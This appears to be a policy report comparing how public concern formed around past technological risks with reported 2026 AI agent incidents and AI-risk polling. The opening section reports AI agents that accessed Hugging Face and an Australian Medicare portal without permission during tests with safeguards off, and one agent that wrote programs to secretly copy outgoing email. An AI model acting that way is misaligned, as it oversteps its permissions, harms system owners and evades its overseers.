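|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes, over two or three days | Yes, but nobody noticed at the time |
| Uncommon | Yes, though other incidents soon came to light | Yes, though it was one of at least four involving Australian government sites |
| Harmful, or revealing greater possible harm | Little harm that the public could see; a warning of worse | The same |
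| Concentrated on a place or community | On technology companies and their customers | On a government agency, with no known injured patients |
| Known to policymakers and the public together | Only partly; the companies knew first | No |

The clearest case of the company, the government and the public learning about an incident at different times comes from Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there began examining the message almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office knew. Government staff then worried that OpenAI would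 announce the incident before they were ready. The public heard about it later that month, after the company and the government had had time to prepare.

The delay was much shorter in July. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the intrusion into Hugging Face to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident that month. Even so, companies could investigate before legislators or voters knew about it.

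Neither incident caused visible harm. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called the direct implications of the Medicare intrusion "minor", although he regarded the incident as serious. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Hindustan Times summit that people were already losing control of AI systems, but so far only in cyberspace. Both incidents meet the weaker form of Birkland's condition, because they revealed that worse could happen. But people can see the danger only if they know something about computers or trust somebody who does. In this respect the incidents resemble Three Mile Island more than the *Exxon Valdez*.

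Advocates could offer the public somebody to blame, but they had no equivalent of Alaska's fishing communities. OpenAI said that its models' actions at Hugging Face were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test, which Stone would call inadvertence. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) presented the same facts as negligence, pointing out that the company had chosen the test and switched off safeguards for it. He called the result a "foreseeable governance failure" and argued that Congress should replace voluntary safety practices with enforceable standards.

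### The official response

American legislators reacted mainly by asking questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August and called for hearings. Anthropic, a rival developer, had disclosed similar incidents. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he called the company's decision to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour "reckless". The investigation brought AI agents before the disaster management subcommittee that Hawley chairs, whose usual subjects include storms and earthquakes.

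The subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, and that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. The day before, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI said the case had no merit. On the same day, Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, urged Congress to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

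Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a more drastic bill that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that legislators appeared to be responding both to the incidents and to an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that week over safety. It adds that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have repeatedly failed in Congress.

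President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" in mid-September. Two months later, his AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, and reviewed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. According to IBTimes UK, the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan plans to hold hearings then. Her immediate reason was a federal watchdog's finding that popular chatbots would help testers plan attacks.

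Australia plans to go further. On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties on developers of the most advanced AI. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and use, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review the government commissioned in September. One was to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm.

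Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, describes the Medicare incident as strengthening an existing plan. The government had committed itself to national AI standards in July, and parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, before either knew about the intrusion. Similarly, people in California already had a proposal on earthquakes when an event made it urgent. In Australia, the victim was the government itself, so ministers had a reason to act without pressure from injured citizens.

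Other interests soon added their own demands in response to the incident. In October, the parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese to recommend placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee also asked for a review of copyright. Copyright has little to do with an intrusion into a health portal, but it has a well-organised constituency in copyright holders. OpenAI itself said it would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

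The Australian rules do not exist yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends that officials consider reporting requirements but creates no new duty. A minister said in September that the government wanted to introduce its bills before the end of 2026. By November, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, only further details were due by the end of the year, and the legislation would follow in 2027. The federal police had not opened a criminal investigation, because they had received no formal report of a crime.

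Meanwhile, disclosure has become faster. OpenAI told Australia's parliamentary committee in October that it now monitors tests as they happen, and that it had informed the state of New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours. In November, it disclosed that an agent had written programs to copy outgoing email secretly, though the agent never ran them. Mandatory reporting would narrow the gap between what companies and everyone else know, which would bring future incidents closer to Birkland's definition. It would also make reports of minor incidents more common. In October, Australia's cybersecurity agency listed the unintended actions of AI agents among the new threats in its annual report. The report also counted more than 4,400 warnings of potentially malicious activity in a year, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. An incident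 without visible victims could easily go unnoticed among so many warnings.

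## How earlier technological risks gained a public, or did not

Earlier technologies, like AI, posed dangers that were uncertain, technical or potentially catastrophic. Some attracted organised opponents and voters' attention within a few years, while scientists and officials dealt with others almost alone. The table compares seven cases.

| Case | Who took it up first | Nearby grievance | Who paid | What changed | How long the public lasted |
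|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Residents near planned reactors; dissenting scientists | A reactor beside one's farm or town | Residents and members of environmental groups | Several governments cut or dropped their building plans | Decades in West Germany; about ten years in France |
| Nuclear freeze, US | An arms researcher and local peace groups | Military budgets; the thought of a bomb on one's own city | Small donors, churches, foundations, a few rich people | No freeze; a disputed effect on arms control | About five years |
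| Toxic waste, US | Residents of Love Canal | Chemicals under homes and a school | Residents at first, then outside donors | A national law on cleaning up waste sites | A few years nationally; much longer near some sites |
| Genetically modified food, Europe | Environmental and consumer groups | Food on one's own plate | Members of existing groups | A halt to approvals, then strict rules | Since about 1996 |
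| Recombinant DNA, US | The researchers themselves | A laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts; little elsewhere | Research agencies; the city | Rules for publicly funded research; a local law | Under a year, in Cambridge |
| Nanotechnology | Scientists, officials and a small campaign group | Hardly any | Governments | Rules on reporting and labelling | None formed |
| Asteroid defence | Astronomers | None | Mainly NASA, the US space agency | A search programme and a deflection test | None formed |

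### Nuclear power

In the early 1970s, the West German state of Baden-Württemberg planned a nuclear power station at Wyhl, a village on the Rhine. Local winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would bring fog and spoil their grapes. In February 1975, they and their neighbours occupied the building site, with help from French activists from across the river. Students and ecologists from the cities joined them and brought wider arguments about radiation, waste and energy policy. One court blocked the station in 1977 and a higher court allowed it in 1982, but it was never built.

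National groups gained their members and best-known victories from similar disputes elsewhere. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, noted that case studies had found good local predictors of protest, including whether a place already had polluting industry, whether the community received money for accepting a reactor, and how secretively local leaders made the decision.

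Herbert Kitschelt wanted to explain why movements with similar aims behaved so differently in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He looked at how easily outsiders could get a hearing from the state and how well the state could carry out its policies.

| | The state usually carries out its policies | Other people can often block them |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get a hearing easily | Sweden: protesters use official channels, and policy changes | United States: protesters use official channels, and policy stalls |
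| Outsiders rarely get a hearing | France: protesters confront the state, and little changes | West Germany: protesters do both, and policy stalls |

The scheme depends heavily on how a researcher classifies each country. Hanspeter Kriesi objected in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* that Kitschelt had mixed permanent institutions with the current balance of power. Kriesi counted only institutions and considered West Germany fairly open because of its federal system and strong courts. *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), which compared three of the same countries, also found the approach too simple to explain the variety of groups and tactics.

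Opponents of nuclear power could delay a reactor without winning in court. Kitschelt knew of no appeals court in the United States or West Germany that had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. But a utility pays interest on a half-built reactor for every year of delay, so even a lost lawsuit could make the next project less attractive. Kriesi argued that when a state is easy to obstruct, challengers can block a new measure much more easily than they can win one. Neighbours of a proposed data centre have this advantage because they only need to stop a permit, whereas advocates of a frontier safety law need the government to act.

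The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 let researchers compare how several movements responded to the same accident. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the anti-nuclear protests reported by one national newspaper in each of four countries. Protest surged in West Germany and did not change in the Netherlands. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations, and France had slightly more protests than before, but they drew few people. Official advice also differed across the Rhine, where German authorities at one end of a bridge told children not to play on the grass and French authorities at the other end declared the lettuces harmless.

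Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people in West Germany had demonstrated against a planned nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, which the main opposition party also opposed. In the Netherlands, an election was weeks away, and the government quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, so protesters had no immediate decision to oppose. France and the Netherlands also received less radiation on average than West Germany and Switzerland, so differences in danger may partly explain the result. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could measure those differences reliably in the first weeks, and that Germans held mass demonstrations even in areas with little fallout.

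Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak also argue that public opinion was more a result of a movement's success than a cause of it. In the table, "balance" is the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found nuclear power worthwhile.

| Country | Share of 1974 nuclear plan achieved by 1988 | Balance in 1978 | Balance in 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
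| Belgium | 132% | +12 | +6 |
| France | 103% | +2 | −3 |
| Switzerland | 84% | −2 | +10 |
| West Germany | 72% | +11 | +19 |
| United Kingdom | 44% | −32 | +1 |
| Netherlands | 11% | +26 | +27 |
| Denmark | 0% | −3 | +49 |
| Italy | 0% | −24 | +46 |

In 1978, opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters in Belgium and France, but not in Denmark or Italy. Belgium and France then exceeded their plans for nuclear power, and opposition weakened. Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that people stop seeing something as a problem when they can do nothing about it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 1987 survey came after Chernobyl. In Italy, voters rejected nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, before the government closed the last plants, so opinion probably helped to cause the policy there. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

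Participation in anti-nuclear protests was highest where movements had partly succeeded. Between 1975 and 1989, protests drew about 26,000 participants per million inhabitants in West Germany and 24,000 in Switzerland, compared with 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France. The Dutch movement had blocked new reactors early and then found it much harder to close the two that already existed. French activists lost hope after 1981, when the Socialists won power and broke their promise to change the nuclear programme.

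Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a draft study of 18 countries, criticised the use of 1974 plans because several governments expanded theirs after the oil crisis. Felix Kolb instead calculated:

share of programme prevented = reactors cancelled, halted or closed ÷ all reactors intended

He left out reactors that closed for purely technical or economic reasons. The share of reactors prevented had no significant correlation with the strength of the movement. It did correlate with hostile public opinion, and even more strongly with division among political leaders. Movements also did better in the four countries that had not yet built a reactor, where governments had less money and prestige to lose.

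These conditions tended to occur together, so Kolb could not fully separate their effects, and protesters may have caused the divisions among politicians. But his result fits the finding in *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* that neither critical opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to change nuclear policy. On this report's ladder, opinion and organisation did not guarantee an electoral effect.

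The German movement outlasted most others, partly because it helped create the Green party, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Many energy experts think this was a mistake. In 2022, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan cost Germany €3–8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths from air pollution, because coal-fired power stations replaced much of the lost electricity.

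### The nuclear freeze

Unlike the winegrowers at Wyhl, who could point to a building site, campaigners against nuclear war had to organise people around a catastrophe that had not happened to them. In 1980, the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists in western Massachusetts put the proposal to local voters. According to the International Disarmament Institute, 59 towns in the state supported a freeze that November, on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency with a promise of higher military spending.

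A local resolution supporting a nuclear freeze gave people something easy to do and a result they could see, even though no town controls a nuclear missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings supported the freeze in March 1982, and that by the middle of that year the campaign had become established in three-quarters of congressional districts. Doctors toured the country describing what a bomb would do to the city they were speaking in. The campaign could also draw on peace groups and churches because, according to *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012), small groups had protested against nuclear weapons ever since the idea of them appeared.

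On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* records that 30 percent of American voters had a nuclear freeze question on their ballots that year, in ten states and 37 cities and counties. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, counts nine states, probably because Wisconsin voted in September and the others in November. The group reports that 10.7 million of about 18 million votes were in favour.

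These majorities had less effect on politicians than their size suggests. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 but voted money for the new MX missile later that month, and the Senate rejected the freeze in October. In 1984 Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, supported the freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan. Voters could support a freeze in a ballot measure and still choose a president for other reasons.

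The movement declined quickly after that, and its national organisation merged with an older peace group in 1987. Reagan had announced new arms talks in May 1982 and softened his language about the Soviet Union in early 1984, which made the danger seem less urgent. Peterson (2011) nevertheless concludes in *Peace through strength* that the White House struggled to find an effective strategy against the campaign and failed to neutralise it.

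Historians disagree about whether the campaign changed arms control. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. The Nation's *Remembering June 12*, a sympathetic account, credits the movement with undercutting Reagan's build-up, and cites polls in which support for higher military spending fell from 61 percent in 1981 to 16 percent in 1985. But spending rose sharply in those years, so many people may have thought the increase was now large enough. Other historians give more credit to Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, or to Reagan's own long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons. The campaign probably made it politically useful for Reagan to negotiate, but it is much harder to show that it produced a treaty five years after its largest march.

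### Toxic waste after Love Canal

Residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls in New York State, faced a danger that was already present. A chemical company had buried about 21,000 tons of waste there in the 1940s and early 1950s, then sold the land to the school board for a dollar. By the late 1970s, chemicals were seeping into basements. In 1978, after a local newspaper investigated, the state advised pregnant women and small children to leave the streets nearest the dump.

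Lois Gibbs, whose son attended the school and was often ill, went door to door and organised the homeowners who remained. According to Thomson's *Toxic Residents*, the residents claimed health as a right of citizenship, a demand the government could not answer with chemical measurements alone. In May 1980, residents held two federal officials in a house for several hours. Within days, President Jimmy Carter agreed to pay for hundreds more families to move temporarily. SUNY Geneseo's *Love Canal* puts the cost of relocating all the families at $17 million.

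In December 1980, Congress passed the law known as Superfund, which made polluters liable for cleaning up old waste sites and taxed the chemical and oil industries to help pay. Gibbs then set up a national organisation to help people near other sites. Her group and others could keep recruiting because thousands of places had dumps. But they could not always keep what they had won. *Love Canal, CERCLA, and deregulation* (2017) quotes the sociologist Stephanie Malin describing how developers sold homes beside the Love Canal dump at 10 to 20 percent below market price, although Gibbs and other former residents had fought the resettlement.

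Government experts thought that the public had overestimated the danger of hazardous waste sites relative to other risks. In 1987, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental problems and found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the staff's own estimates of risk. The staff considered the sites less dangerous than indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that attracted far less concern. But in 2011, the economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found that Superfund cleanups reduced birth defects among babies born near the sites by roughly 20 to 25 percent.

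### Genetically modified food

European shoppers turned against genetically modified (GM) food although nobody had shown that it harmed them. In March 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". The first large shipments of American GM soya reached Europe that autumn. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which already had members and staff, could describe the soya as another food that officials were asking people to trust.

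A shopper also has less reason to free ride than a citizen with a petition, because anyone who avoids GM food personally gets whatever benefit there is, and another brand costs little more. A few supermarket chains sold much of Europe's food, and once one had promised to remove GM ingredients, its rivals risked losing customers if they did not do the same. European governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998 and resumed only in 2004, after the European Union had adopted strict rules on labelling and on tracing ingredients.

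American farmers adopted the same crops quickly. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* reports that by 2000 they used GM seed for over half of their soybeans and over 70 percent of their cotton. The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* says that the United States devotes almost 600 times as much land to GM crops as the European Union does, though it has only about 1.4 times as much cropland. American agencies mostly judge the finished food, whereas European law requires separate approval for GM food because of how it is made. Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, calls these distinct regulatory paradigms.

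National character is a poor explanation for the difference. Research from the 1980s had found the politics of technological risk more contentious in America than in Europe, according to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, which attributes the later reversal to a new European approach to risk, especially in food safety. Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel also pointed to Europe's smaller biotechnology industry. Their figures for 1996–97, reported by the trade publication Just Food, show about 1,300 American companies employing 153,000 people, compared with 485 companies and 39,000 people in the European Union. Europe had a food scandal, a weaker industry and well-established campaign groups at the same time, so comparing it with America alone can't show which mattered most.

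Americans later campaigned for labels on GM food. Vermont passed a law requiring them in 2014, but in 2016 Congress replaced state labelling laws with a weaker national rule. That year, a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. European campaigners had thus won rules that most experts thought unnecessary for protecting health. But many of them also objected to corporate control of seeds or wanted to know what they were buying, and the safety evidence doesn't resolve those concerns.

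### Recombinant DNA and Cambridge

Twenty years before GM soya reached Europe, biologists restricted their own work on the technique behind it. The technique, known as recombinant DNA, joins genes from different organisms, and some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. In 1974, the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, the researchers complied.

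In February 1975, about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the research could resume. They matched each type of experiment to a level of protection. Riskier work required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and the participants agreed to defer the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into rules for its grant holders in 1976. It began relaxing them at the end of the decade, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than biologists had feared.

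The scientists agreed so quickly partly because they kept the subject narrow. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, and the rules did not bind private companies. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research more broadly, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research, though it is unclear from the record whether this is because the precautions worked or because the danger was small.

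Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, insisted on taking part. In 1976, Harvard University planned a laboratory there for moderately risky experiments, in an old building with a persistent ant problem. Some Harvard biologists objected and took their case to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing critic of the university, who held crowded public hearings. The city council asked for a halt to the work and appointed a board of residents that included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business.

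The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977, it recommended that the research go ahead with somewhat stricter precautions than the national rules required, and in February the council made these precautions law for everyone in the city, including companies. Biotechnology firms later clustered in Cambridge, and some observers think clear local rules helped to attract them, although Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted firms anyway. The residents had shown that laypeople could decide how much risk was acceptable once experts had explained the choices, but the dispute produced no lasting national movement.

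### Nanotechnology and asteroids

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at scales from a few atoms to a few hundred, seemed likely to cause a similar dispute. In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world, a disaster that became known as "grey goo". In the early 2000s, ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation, called for a moratorium on some nanomaterials. But American surveys that decade found that most people had heard little or nothing about the technology. In 2006, around a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, so nanotechnology had not harmed the one obvious group of victims.

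Experts and officials worked on the more ordinary danger that very small particles might be toxic. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat such particles as new substances. The European Union later required companies to label them in cosmetics, and France required manufacturers and importers to report them. These rules gave regulators information and made companies do some paperwork and testing, but did little to stop anyone from selling a product. Nobody has demonstrated anything like grey goo, so the lack of public alarm may have been reasonable.

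Asteroid defence went further, though it had no public. In the 1990s, astronomers persuaded Congress to take an interest, helped by a comet that struck Jupiter in 1994. In 1998, NASA set out to find 90 percent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and it reached that goal about a decade later. In September 2022, it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened the orbit by about half an hour. This was the first time people had shown they could change the path of an object in space.

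Many people approved of the programme, but almost nobody organised to support it. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 62 percent of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 13 percent for returning astronauts to the Moon. The B612 Foundation, a private group that included former astronauts, tried to raise about $450 million for a telescope to search for asteroids, but donors gave far too little and it dropped the plan. In 2013, an exploding meteor injured about 1,500 people around Chelyabinsk in Russia, and no mass movement followed. NASA's budget for the work grew from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, but the increase had begun before the explosion.

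This arrangement proved weak when the work became more expensive. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020, but for years it provided little of the money needed. NASA had found fewer than half of them by the deadline, and politicians probably lost no votes over the missed target.

### How far the cases can be compared

All four national publics had a grievance that people could connect with their own home, food, taxes or city. These cases don't establish that such a grievance is essential, because people remember them for the publics that formed, and nobody has a list of the local complaints about technology that never spread. There were probably many, judging by Cambridge, where the issue stayed mostly local even though residents had a laboratory, a suspicious mayor and Nobel laureates on both sides.

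Comparisons between places that faced roughly the same danger are more informative. Chernobyl alarmed people across Western Europe, but the largest protests took place where a movement was already active and had a project to oppose. The same GM crops met strong resistance in Europe and little in the United States. In both cases, pre-existing organisations and political conflicts explain more of the difference in opposition than the physical danger does.

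Asteroid impacts and nuclear war are also worth comparing, because in both cases people feared a catastrophe they had not experienced. An asteroid impact is an accident in Stone's sense, with nobody to blame. The nuclear freeze campaign could blame the American and Soviet governments, and its demand was short enough to print on a ballot paper. The campaign also had photographs of Hiroshima, while advocates concerned about catastrophic AI risk have nothing comparable.

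Experts without a public achieved most when no powerful group had to give up much. Asteroid searches gave work to astronomers and aerospace companies at a small cost to taxpayers. The biologists at Asilomar temporarily restricted their own work and resisted when Congress tried to restrict it. None of the three expert-led cases involved closing or seriously delaying a profitable industry, which some proposals on advanced AI would require. Opponents of nuclear power did force such closures or delays in countries where they had allies among politicians and could obstruct one project at a time.

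## What people think about AI risk and how much it weighs with them

Americans who want to restrain AI already have most of the public on their side, at least in polls, whereas opponents of nuclear power often faced a divided public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October, found that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

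Most Americans also want the government to do more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86 percent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that two-thirds of them thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 54 percent of Republicans.

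People worry most about harms they already face or expect soon. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33 percent that it would cause human extinction. Sixty-six percent opposed building new data centres in the United States, and 72 percent opposed having one in their own community. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025.

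Concern crosses party lines but is stronger among Democrats. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the September survey reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Neither party has gained much from this concern. In the ABC poll, 49 percent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, which leaves many worried voters with no obvious party to support.

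The United States is one of the more worried countries. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Half of Americans said it did, compared with 34 percent in the median country and 16 percent in South Korea. But people elsewhere have similar fears. Job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI, and misuse were among the most common concerns in a June 2026 survey by the research company Public First, which covered countries including Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and Germany (GZERO Media, 2026).

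### How many people fear extinction

Between a quarter and three-quarters of Americans fear that AI will end humanity, depending on the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the lowest figure, from a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the American magazine The Argument, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Two YouGov surveys found shares between these extremes. The 2023 survey asked about AI, and the early 2026 survey asked about "a technology" without naming one.

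| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Their concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Their concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | The likelihood that AI causes human extinction | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Their concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
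| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Quinnipiac's question set a low bar, because something can "potentially threaten" survival without being likely to end it. The word "concerned" also combines how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be, so a person who puts the chance at 1 percent may still be very concerned. The questions about likelihood and risk avoid much of this ambiguity, and their results suggest that around 30 percent of Americans consider extinction a serious prospect.

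Comparing the 46 percent from 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73 percent would therefore exaggerate any rise in fear. The two YouGov questions are more alike, although the second was about technology in general, and the answers show no increase by early 2026. YouGov asked both questions before the incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia. Quinnipiac did repeat a broader question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, little changed from March.

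Question wording also affects how drastic a policy people seem to want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. A temporary halt with a stated purpose probably appeals to some people who would reject a permanent one.

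### How little the issue weighs

Every month, Gallup asks roughly a thousand Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" They answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. In July 2026, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent immigration, 11 percent the economy in general and 11 percent the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). AI has no category of its own. Less than half a percent of respondents named a problem in the nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology.

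That category rose slightly during 2026, if at all. It stayed below half a percent from January to July, apart from 1 percent in April, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts it at 1 percent in August and September. Because Gallup rounds its figures, the true increase may be as small as from 0.4 to 0.6 percent. Some people who worry about AI may have answered "jobs", but only 1 percent named unemployment in July. By September, reports of runaway AI agents had not made the public see AI as a leading national problem.

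Wide support for regulation is compatible with such a low ranking. Respondents can approve of safety standards without giving up another priority, but Gallup's respondents named only about 1.3 problems each in July, so AI had to displace inflation or immigration to be counted.

Survey questions that let people rate every goal as important don't measure salience. In the Associated Press survey, about eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, but most also gave high importance to the other goals listed, including economic growth and limiting environmental harm. Such answers show that people support a goal, but they are weak evidence that it will affect how people vote.

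In The Argument's survey, 27 percent of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or 25 percent of all voters, did not put AI in their top two. The figures also imply that only about a third of the voters who did prioritise AI thought extinction was likely, though rounding makes that share very uncertain. Even voters who prioritise AI may therefore care mostly about something other than catastrophe.

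Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, shows how such beliefs can coexist. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate people, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". As research on fear would predict, a person who sees no useful response to a danger has little reason to treat it as a political issue.

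### The case for talking about jobs and children

If people already fear AI but give it little weight, advocates have to decide which fear to emphasise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that advocates should talk about everyday harms because warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting movement. The writers come from the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risks, the campaigning agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. All three have a professional interest in how to mobilise people, although the writers take the risk of extinction seriously and say that warnings about it moved them.

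The first source of evidence was a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 60 percent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57 percent about jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. About 60 percent of respondents were also concerned about losing control of AI, so the survey alone gives little reason to favour the everyday harms over loss of control.

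The researchers also looked for people campaigners could recruit. They asked respondents to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposed statements, combined answers that tended to go together, and used a statistical model to sort people into 20 groups. They recommended two of these groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, use AI a great deal and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are older, better off and worried about society. The researchers chose these groups partly because their members already voted, protested or signed petitions more than most, so the study identifies likely activists but doesn't show that any message would move them to act.

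The second source was a message test with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas a rating scale lets them call everything important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

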